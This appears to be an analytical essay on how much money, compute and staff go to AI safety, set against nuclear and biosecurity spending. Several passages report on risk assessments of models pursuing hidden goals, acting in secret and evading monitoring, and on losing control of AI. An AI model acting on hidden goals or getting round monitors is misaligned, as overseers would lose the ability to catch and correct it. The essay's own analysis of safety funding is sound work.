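| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
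| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded twice, four got lower grades in 2026 and only Meta got a higher one. Part of the decline may come from two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company is doing less to prevent catastrophe. The grades for existential safety are more relevant here, and the best of them is a D+. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Keeping such a promise might reduce risk more than hiring another hundred researchers, even though it requires hardly any staff.

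Reviews of a company's own risk assessment come closer to measuring results. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave a low rating to the risk that the company's models would pursue unintended goals in important settings. It based this rating on several claims, including that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, that hidden bad goals were unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm.

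METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

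The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access when it later reviewed a different danger, that AI systems might take over AI research. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

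If current models are safe because their abilities are limited, most of the money spent on aligning them has not yet prevented much harm, but it could prevent more later if the methods still work on stronger models. Suppose a weak model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and a strong one has a 1 in 100 chance, and the same safety methods halve both. The methods prevent a thousand times as much risk in the strong model. Under the effect test, research that will still work on later models should therefore count, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are a reason to count it for less. The purpose test counts the full salary of everyone involved, whether or not the work succeeds.

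### Low, middle and high estimates of staff spending

All three estimates start from Olson's count and leave out computing power.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at four companies, March 2026 | 373 | 373 | 373 |
| Growth since March | None | 25% | 50% |
| Safety staff at other AI companies | 0 | 60 | 150 |
| Share of these staff whose work counts | 50% | 80% | 100% |
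| Extra staff in security, moderation, compliance and policy | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| People counted | 187 | 421 | 1,710 |
| Yearly cost per person | $600,000 | $1 million | $1.3 million |
| **Total** | **$110 million** | **$420 million** | **$2.2 billion** |

The low estimate applies the purpose test strictly, on the guess that half of the people Olson counted work on ordinary product problems. Its cost per person is the top of the 2023 range, which included some computing but probably too little for employee shares. The middle estimate applies the same test more generously. The high estimate counts all eight activities in full, except routine training on human feedback. Its cost per person assumes a salary of $350,000, 30% more for taxes, benefits and offices, and Anthropic's figure of $880,000 in shares.

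The growth rates are also guesses. OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026, but many of the new jobs may be in sales. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related roles rose over a year from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's job openings, and from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's. Openings don't measure actual hiring, but the shift suggests that safety staff may be growing more slowly than the companies' total staff.

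The high estimate exceeds the low one mainly because it counts about nine times as many people, while its cost per person is only about twice as large. Its weakest assumption is the 1,000 extra staff. Counting them at a quarter of their cost, which is closer to the effect test, would lower the high estimate to about $1.2 billion.

The middle estimate for companies is 13 times the $32 million calculated for 2023, but less than a quarter of the $1.85 billion that charities may give to AI safety in 2026. Adding company staff therefore changes the AI total less than critics of charity-only figures might expect. The high estimate matches the narrow biosecurity total of $2.2 billion, but it uses a looser definition, so it should be compared with the middle totals of $5.3 billion for biosecurity and about $20 billion for nuclear risk.

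## Computing power used for safety research

Frontier AI companies spend more on chips than on people, so estimates based on staff probably miss most of their safety spending. Anthropic's figures suggest that its safety research uses computing power worth $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year. That is about three to four times the middle estimate of $420 million for safety staff at all the companies combined.

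### How a company divides its chips

A frontier AI company uses its chips mainly to run finished models for customers (inference), to train stronger models and test better ways to build them (capability research), and to do safety research. These uses compete for the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that the company can move chips from one use to another.

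Safety research needs chips because many of its experiments involve training or running large models. For example, researchers testing whether a training method stops a model from lying might train ten versions of the model, give each version thousands of tasks, and use another model to read all the answers. Other safety work, such as monitoring AI agents, uses chips for as long as the agents are running.

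These chips can easily cost more than the researchers who use them. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year and runs 500 chips continuously at $2 an hour each, the chips cost about $8.8 million a year. A researcher who mostly reads and writes might use almost none, so the ratio of chip costs to staff costs varies widely between projects.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, about half of its operating costs. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026).

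### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for aligning AI far more capable than people. The pledge did not cover computing power it acquired later.

After OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never kept its promise, citing about six people familiar with the team. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and the team's total never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

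The pledge was vague enough to leave OpenAI some defence. One person told Fortune, Quartz noted, that the company had never made clear whether the team would get 20% each year for four years or 5% each year. OpenAI also wrote in 2024 that it had promised the computing power to AI safety research, not to that team in particular. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep the promise. But it refused the team's requests and then closed the team, which is strong evidence that it was not on course to do so, and it has published no figures showing that other safety teams received the chips instead.

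Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised amount would now be a very small share of the company's computing power. OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, when it reached 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. (The industry measures capacity by the electricity that data centres can draw.) That implies about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023. A fifth of that is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, and if it reaches 12, that share would fall to about 0.35%. Both percentages could be several times higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, or a quarter as high if the promise meant 5% a year.

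The pledge was still large compared with other safety spending in 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If spending also tripled in 2024 and 2025, it was about $1.9 billion in 2023, and 20% of that is $370 million. The estimate for all safety spending at the four relevant companies that year was $32 million. If the team received 1% to 2% of computing power, as reported, it would have used $19 million to $37 million worth a year, and including even that amount might have doubled the estimate.

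### Proposals for minimum shares

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Their proposal covers salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" includes work on problems such as bias that could not cause a global catastrophe. A company could therefore meet the target while spending much less than a third on preventing such a catastrophe.

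*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a more detailed proposal. The group wants the US government to be able to slow the development of the most capable models. One option would require each company to use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that little harm would result if companies secretly used all of it for capability research, and would rise if the rule seemed to work.

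The group doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their own projects and most projects probably contribute to both. It therefore proposes that companies publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety computing. A company that used these chips to build a stronger model would then pay the whole cost while its competitors got the results for free. However, researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's real systems, since publication would reveal how those systems work, and experiments on older or simpler systems might teach them less about the real ones.

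Companies could also meet the minimum by donating computing power to non-profits. At Anthropic's current rate of spending, 25% would be about $10 billion a year, more than five times what charities are expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

Neither proposal is in force. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and promised to monitor their models' alignment. But as Gan points out, the accord sets no minimum for computing power used for safety research.

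### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled where extra computing power for safety should come from. The model starts with a company that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The 5% is an assumption, so it is not evidence of how much computing power any company uses for safety research.

In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, and the chance of catastrophe in any month is proportional to $e^{-S}$. Knowledge grows at a speed that depends on *s*, safety's share of computing power. Compared with its speed at a 5% share, that speed is

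$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated chips, such as studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by 21%, and raising it from 5% to 20% speeds up learning by 50%. An extra percentage point adds half as much speed at 20% as at 5%. Under logarithmic returns it would add a quarter as much, so Gan's assumption gives more reason to keep adding money to a well-funded field. But Gan chose the square root rather than deriving it from data on safety research.

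Chips for more safety research have to come from customers or from capability research. If they come from customers, customers lose services now. If they come from capability research, powerful AI arrives later. That gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better AI systems, and the company runs risky ones for longer before it reaches the next stage. In the model, halving capability research delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by only about four months, partly because the company keeps adding chips.

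Gan's main scenario starts with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during that period, a figure from the AI Futures Project's example. Raising safety research's share of computing power to about 15%, with the whole increase taken from customer services, lowers the chance to 58%. Doing more of the research early lowers it to 51% for the same loss of services, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk throughout the rest of the period. If the starting risk is 25%, the second approach lowers it to 14%. These figures follow from the assumed risks and returns, so a donor can't use them to work out how much safety a billion dollars of computing buys.

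In the model, whether safety research should get its computing power from customers or from capability research depends partly on how much research already uses. When capability research uses more than about 64% of the total, taking chips from it achieves the same reduction in risk with less loss to customers. Gan compares this threshold with Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, in which serving paying customers took up at most 27% of computing spending. At least 73% went to other uses, which Gan takes as a reason to fund safety by slowing capability research.

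That 73% also includes safety research, the company's internal use of its models and free use by others, so it doesn't measure capability research alone. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64%. Estimates for other years and companies range from about half of OpenAI's computing spending in 2025 to about three-quarters in 2024. The assumed 50% for capability research is plausible but near the bottom of that range.

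### From 1% to 20% of Anthropic's computing power

At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, so a small difference in the share used for safety research makes a large difference to total safety spending.

| Safety's share | Cost per year | Similar or smaller totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.4 billion | Safety staff at all companies, middle estimate: $0.42 billion |
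| 5% | $2 billion | Narrow biosecurity total: $2.2 billion |
| 20% | $8 billion | Narrow nuclear total: $3.7 billion |

Anthropic has published one measurement that helps to narrow this range. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is a share of research computing, so applying it to all $40 billion would give too high a figure. If between half and 73% of Anthropic's computing power goes to research, safety's share of the total is

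$$6\% \times 50\% = 3\% \quad \text{to} \quad 6\% \times 73\% \approx 4.4\%$$

or $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year. That is the best available estimate for any company, and it makes Gan's 5% look like a reasonable guess, if slightly high.

However, a single week may not be typical. Safety's share would have been unusually low if Anthropic was training a large new model that week, or unusually high if safety teams were testing a model just before its release. Gan adds that the estimate relied on "best-effort labels", so some projects may be in the wrong category.

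The yearly rate also overstates what Anthropic will spend in 2026, because its costs have risen quickly. It spent about $19 billion in the first nine months. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, and safety's share will be $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion. The yearly rate is still a better guide to the spending a donor would be adding to now.

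Spending by other companies could easily double the total. If 1% to 4% of OpenAI's expected $50 billion goes to safety, that adds $0.5 billion to $2 billion, although the only reported share is old and was for a team that no longer exists. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would add more, but they have published nothing that could be used to estimate how much.

Including safety compute could change how AI safety ranks against nuclear risk. Without it, charities' expected giving in 2026, the narrow government total and the middle estimate for company staff come to about $2.4 billion for AI safety, and nuclear risk receives about one and a half times as much. Adding Anthropic's safety compute at the current yearly rate raises the AI safety total to between $3.6 billion and $4.2 billion, about the same as the narrow nuclear total. Adding OpenAI's as well would probably make AI safety the larger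 field by this rule.

### What price to put on a chip

The figures above use what Anthropic pays for computing, but one could instead count the sales it could have made by using the same chips for customers. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers cost at most 27% of $8.9 billion, or $2.4 billion, and brought in $16.3 billion. That is nearly $7 in sales for each dollar of computing. By that measure, Anthropic gives up as much as $14 billion in sales when it uses $2 billion of computing power for safety research.

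The real loss is probably less than $14 billion, because a company with much more capacity to sell would have to lower its prices or find new customers. But it is unlikely to be zero, since Anthropic told investors that demand had historically exceeded its capacity. The $14 billion figure helps in judging how much a company is willing to sacrifice for safety, but it is a poor measure for comparing fields, because the nuclear and biosecurity totals count what governments pay for equipment and staff, not what those resources could have earned elsewhere.

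Cost is also an imperfect measure. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so its bill presumably includes their profits. Google DeepMind uses chips that its parent company owns, so the same experiment may look cheaper there. The best common price for judging neglectedness would be what a non-profit would pay to rent the chips, because a donor would have to pay that much to fund the work instead.

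### Mixed projects and required tests

Some computing improves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that using 25% of a company's chips for safety research would speed up capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would classify mixed work, which helps both safety and capabilities, as capability research to stop companies from getting around a slowdown by relabelling projects. That is sensible for a regulator but would make an estimate of safety spending too low. Suppose a company spends 3% of a $40 billion computing budget on work that helps only safety and 5% on mixed work. Its safety spending is $1.2 billion if mixed work is excluded and $3.2 billion if all of it is included.

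A fairer method counts only the extra computing that safety requires. If a training run would cost $100 million without its safety exercises and $108 million with them, $8 million counts as safety spending. This works when engineers can remove the safety part and still have a useful run, but not when a whole experiment serves both safety and capabilities, as when researchers study how a model plans. An estimator then has to choose what share to count as safety, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

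Pre-release tests raise a similar problem. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems shows how dangerous the model is, but also how useful it might be to a security company. If a company would run the test for product reasons anyway, only the additional attempts needed to judge the danger count as extra safety spending. Tests required by law still count as safety spending.

Misuse filters are another borderline case, because they run whenever customers use a model and so use more computing power as sales grow. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company's accounts, which uses invented numbers, these filters use 4% of computing power and research that doesn't improve capabilities uses another 4%. If all of that research were about safety, counting the filters too would raise the safety share from 4% to 8%.

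### Why outsiders can't check the share

A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that doesn't show what the work is for. Researchers use the same chips, and often the same code, whether they are making a model more honest or better at mathematics. Even the AI company may lack good records. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it plans and assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

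Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and with what code and data. People and AI systems would then classify the jobs, and the company would publish each category's share of computing power about every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability research. An outside auditor would check the results, and ideally the law would punish false reports. Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version would stop a company determined to cheat, but they argue that stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, the error could be larger than the total amount used for safety research.

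Anthropic has taken some steps towards outside checks. The company said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would give independent evaluators access to internal data so they could monitor figures such as how it divides its computing power. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with evaluators inside the company had begun.

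Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. A detailed account of how the company uses its chips might be confidential for the same reason, so outsiders may get a safety percentage that evaluators have checked without seeing which projects it includes.

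## Counting people and papers instead of money

A headcount measures a field's workforce in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one FTE. Counting people avoids having to decide what a chip is worth or what counts as normal pay. AI safety looks considerably more neglected by headcount than by spending, because the field spends so much per person.

### Volunteers, beginners and scarce experts

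Spending totals undercount people who work for little or nothing. Suppose one campaign group has ten full-time volunteers and another has ten full-time staff who cost $150,000 each. The first adds nothing to a spending total and the second adds $1.5 million, but each adds ten FTEs to a headcount. The same problem affects university research, where a doctoral student may earn a tenth of what a company pays for similar work.

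A headcount is also useful when a field has money but too few people to use it. METR, which evaluates AI models, has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs but can't find enough suitable people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Grantmaking has a similar shortage. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants, so if charities give the expected $1.85 billion in 2026, even 60 grantmakers would each have to place about $31 million. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that most of the new money depends on very few advisers who can find and vet projects.

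AI safety is mainly short of experienced people. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If each fellow works full-time for three months, they add 500 FTEs over the year. But most are beginners who need supervision, and the field has few senior researchers to provide it. 80,000 Hours also thinks that the best people achieve considerably more than their colleagues, but a headcount doesn't show this because it counts a new fellow and a leading expert equally.

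Counting people also leaves out differences in equipment. A researcher with a laptop counts as one FTE, and so does a researcher running 500 chips at a total cost of about $8.8 million a year.

### McAleese's counts for 2022 and 2025

The most detailed headcount of AI safety comes from Stephen McAleese, who has counted the field twice. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) divides the field into technical research and non-technical work such as policy and advocacy.

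| | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 300 | about 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | about 100 | about 500 | 71% |
| **Total** | **about 400** | **about 1,100** | **40%** |

McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The number of FTEs at each one was "an intuitive guess" based on this information. The 2025 lists include 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones.

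McAleese's growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, are lower than those in the table. They come from curves fitted to the whole period from 2010 to 2025, and are probably too low because the method overstates staff numbers in the early years. It assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the real number at three or four at the end of 2016. A commenter who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, against about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high.

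Commenters thought some of the numbers for AI companies were too low. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. McAleese replied that this list covers teams working full-time on technical safety, so it could miss many people who work on safety some of the time. The non-technical list adds ten people each at DeepMind and OpenAI but has no entry for Anthropic. Olson later counted about 373 safety staff at these three companies and xAI. Using that figure instead of McAleese's 105 would raise the total to nearly 1,400.

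The numbers for some institutes look too high. The list counts 25 people at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of them do relevant work, because the centre also studies ethics and the humanities. The 2022 count, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, had the same problem. A commenter objected to the ten people it listed at the Leverhulme Centre, among others, and suggested that a total of about 55 non-technical researchers would be more accurate. Some of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work may therefore come from how generously McAleese counted broad institutes.

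The 2025 total is more likely to be too low than too high. An academic who works on technical safety pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, and that many researchers do such work elsewhere. China is an obvious gap. The lists include fewer than 50 people at Chinese organisations, but the research group Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Another commenter inferred that the current estimate might be 50% to 100% too low, because McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between the two counts. That argument is weaker, because part of the rise comes from the change in how the model treats early years.

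According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the people reached by the training charity BlueDot Impact now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the whole field had only 1,100 people, BlueDot would have reached about nine in ten of them, which is hard to believe. But BlueDot may define an AI safety job more loosely than McAleese does.

80,000 Hours has changed its estimate several times. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) raised it from 300 to 400 FTEs. 80,000 Hours now estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. McAleese's fitted growth rates would give about 1,400 people at dedicated organisations in 2026, or about 1,500 using the faster growth since 2022. For the wider field, 3,000 is a reasonable estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

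### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

Counting papers can pick up researchers whom a list of organisations misses. A 2026 study, with a grant from BlueDot, covered all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four categories:

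- safety of frontier AI, including misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Only the first category counted as AI safety. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

| Year | AI safety | All topics | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
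| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's count of technical staff only doubled. Most of the difference seems to come from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. The study searched the full text of safety papers for links to listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found links in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 it could check from 2026. This supports the academic's complaint about the headcount.

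However, the growth in papers probably overstates the growth in work on catastrophic risk. The study classified papers by topic, not purpose, and did not score their relevance to catastrophic risk. The largest topic was interpretability, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Another 298 were about adversarial robustness, making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Some of that work could help contain a dangerous system, but some of it mainly makes products more reliable. The four categories are also not clearly separated, and researchers may now describe ordinary work as safety research because the subject has become popular.

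In other ways the count is too low, because it leaves out blog posts, company reports and papers that the conferences rejected, which together make up a large part of the field. The study found only nine papers on controlling models that may have bad goals and 26 on policy and governance.

Counting papers at machine-learning conferences also can't show how AI safety ranks against nuclear and biological risk, because arms-control analysts and vaccine developers rarely publish there. Even a count across all journals would mislead, because it would miss work such as inspecting nuclear fuel.

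### Nuclear inspectors and biosecurity staff

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 870 people in the department that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. About 275 of them are inspectors who regularly visit nuclear sites. The headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number, perhaps because it includes people who inspect less often. The agency has about 2,500 employees in all, according to CNN, but many work on reactor safety, medicine or other peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

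This one department is therefore more than three-quarters the size of McAleese's entire AI safety field. Its workload is also large. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the department's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, which is roughly 50 days each. According to the IAEA, they carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. The amount of nuclear material under the agency's watch grew by 24% between 2010 and 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, so if the number of inspectors stayed constant, each would have had more to monitor.

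The IAEA does part of its monitoring with cameras. An IAEA presentation with figures that match 2018 lists 1,563 surveillance cameras, 137 remotely monitored facilities, 918 staff and contractors, and a budget of 157.5 million, presumably in euros. That is about €172,000 per person, including spending on equipment.

The department is only a small part of the nuclear field, which also includes American nonproliferation programmes, diplomats and independent analysts. At $350,000 per person, the figure the Institute for Progress used for officials at the American AI centre, the narrow nuclear total of $3.7 billion would pay for about 10,600 people. The true number could be much lower, because nonproliferation programmes also buy detectors, ship uranium and build secure stores.

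For biosecurity, the same method converts the narrow total of $2.2 billion into 6,300 full-time equivalent staff. That is almost certainly too many, since much of the money buys vaccines and drugs. If a third of it pays for staff, the workforce is about 2,100. The headcounts of large health organisations are a poor guide. The World Health Organization employs over 8,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours, as quoted in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, but most of them deal with diseases and health problems that could never threaten civilisation.

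### How cost per person reverses a ranking

The number of FTEs in a field equals its spending divided by the cost of one FTE. Two fields with equal budgets can therefore have very different workforces. For AI safety, take $3.9 billion, the middle of the range that includes charities, governments, company staff and Anthropic's safety compute, and a workforce of 3,000:

$$\text{AI safety: } \frac{\$3.9 \text{ billion}}{3{,}000 \text{ people}} = \$1.3 \text{ million per person}$$

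$$\text{Nuclear: } \frac{\$3.7 \text{ billion}}{\$350{,}000 \text{ per person}} \approx 10{,}600 \text{ people}$$

AI safety receives about 5% more money than nuclear risk, so it is slightly less neglected by spending. But it is much more neglected by headcount, because the nuclear risk field has about three and a half times as many people.

The reversal depends on the nuclear cost per person. If nuclear programmes spend more than about $1.2 million per employee, they have fewer than 3,000 staff and the ranking is the same by both measures. That seems unlikely given the IAEA's costs, though American programmes with large construction projects must cost more per person. The AI figure may also be too high, because charities have promised some of the $3.9 billion for work in later years by people not yet hired.

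Someone choosing a career should give more weight to headcount than to spending. An experienced manager who joins a field with plenty of money and few managers can put some of that money to use, whereas another donor would only add to it. A donor should usually give more weight to spending, unless the grant would train or attract people who would not otherwise enter the field.

A small workforce can still be enough. McAleese argued that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem, and compared AI safety with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers according to figures from ChatGPT. A commenter replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. The genome project also had a clear endpoint, which AI safety lacks.

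### AI agents as researchers

Headcounts like McAleese's become less informative as AI agents do more of the research, because they include only people. Many employees of frontier AI companies expect agents to fully automate AI research and development within a year or two, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. 80,000 Hours thinks companies might start with thousands or millions of AI workers and eventually run hundreds of millions.

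Adding agents to a headcount wouldn't work well either, because an agent has no fixed working day. A researcher might start 200 copies of a model at noon and stop them ten minutes later. A better measure is how much more work each person can finish. Suppose a safety project takes 100 days, of which a researcher spends 20 choosing questions and checking results and 80 running experiments. If agents run the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so the researcher can finish about 3.6 times as many projects. Even if the experiments took no time, the 20 days of human work would limit the gain to a factor of five. Full automation would remove that limit, but only if people were willing to trust safety research that nobody had checked.

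Spending totals reflect this change better than headcounts, because safety compute includes the chips that run the agents. But they would not show a shortage of people able to check the agents' work. Demand in AI safety has already been moving towards senior researchers, partly because of progress in AI, so the number of experts who can supervise such work may soon be a better measure than total staff.

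Agents will probably change the three fields by different amounts. Much of AI safety research happens entirely on computers, so agents could multiply its output quickly. They could also help the IAEA review camera footage and help biologists design vaccines. But inspectors still have to travel to plants to take samples, and researchers running vaccine trials still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond. The same number of people could therefore soon do far more research in AI safety than in the other two fields.

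## Spending compared with the size of the risk and with spending on AI itself

A field can receive more money than another and still get too little for the size of its risk. Suppose a town spends $2 million a year on flood defences and $1 million on fire engines, but floods threaten ten times as much damage as fires. If money works about equally well in both, flood defence is underfunded relative to fire engines. AI safety could be in the same position. Under the purpose test, it receives about $3.9 billion a year from charities, governments, company staff budgets and Anthropic's safety compute, compared with $3.7 billion for nuclear risk and $2.2 billion for biosecurity.

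### Spending per unit of risk

The simplest adjustment is to divide the spending on each risk by the chance of catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

| Field | Yearly spending | Ord's risk estimate | Spending per percentage point |
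|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3.9 billion | 10% | $0.39 billion |
| Biosecurity | $2.2 billion | 3.3% | $0.66 billion |
| Nuclear risk | $3.7 billion | 0.1% | $37 billion |

AI safety gets nearly twice as much money as biosecurity but only about 60% as much per percentage point of risk. That result depends on putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. If the chance is 1%, AI safety gets six times as much per point as biosecurity, and if it is just under 6%, the two fields get the same amount per point. The nuclear figure depends just as much on the risk estimate. Ord counts only wars from which humanity would never recover, so a donor who also cares about a war that kills 500 million people would use a much higher estimate.

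Dividing by risk also ignores how much the work achieves. A commenter called Linch allowed for this in the 2023 forum thread *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar in a field is worth *k*/*R*, where *k* combines importance and tractability and *R* is current spending. Two fields are equally good places for that dollar when

$$\frac{k_{\text{AI}}}{R_{\text{AI}}} = \frac{k_{\text{bio}}}{R_{\text{bio}}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_{\text{AI}} = \frac{k_{\text{AI}}}{k_{\text{bio}}} \times R_{\text{bio}}$$

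Linch assumed that biosecurity spending was $1 billion a year. If AI safety is ten times as important and tractable as biosecurity, proportionate spending on it would be $10 billion a year, rising to $100 billion if it is a hundred times as important and tractable. Commenters estimated that AI safety spending in 2022 was about $300 million, which would have to grow about 33-fold to reach even $10 billion.

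The $300 million estimate was probably too high. It included a guess of $100 million from FTX, about three times what the FTX Future Fund had promised by that August, and a generous share of Open Philanthropy's grants for recruiting people to the wider movement. But any overestimate doesn't change the parity point, which depends only on biosecurity spending and the ratio.

If AI risk is ten times as large as biological risk, AI safety would need $22 billion to match biosecurity's $2.2 billion in proportion to the risk. If it is three times as large, AI safety would need $6.6 billion. At $3.9 billion, AI safety has passed parity only if the ratio is below about 1.8. Nobody can measure this ratio. Linch found the arguments for a ratio above one hundred unconvincing but said that some people accept them. Doubling the biosecurity budget would also double the AI safety spending needed for parity.

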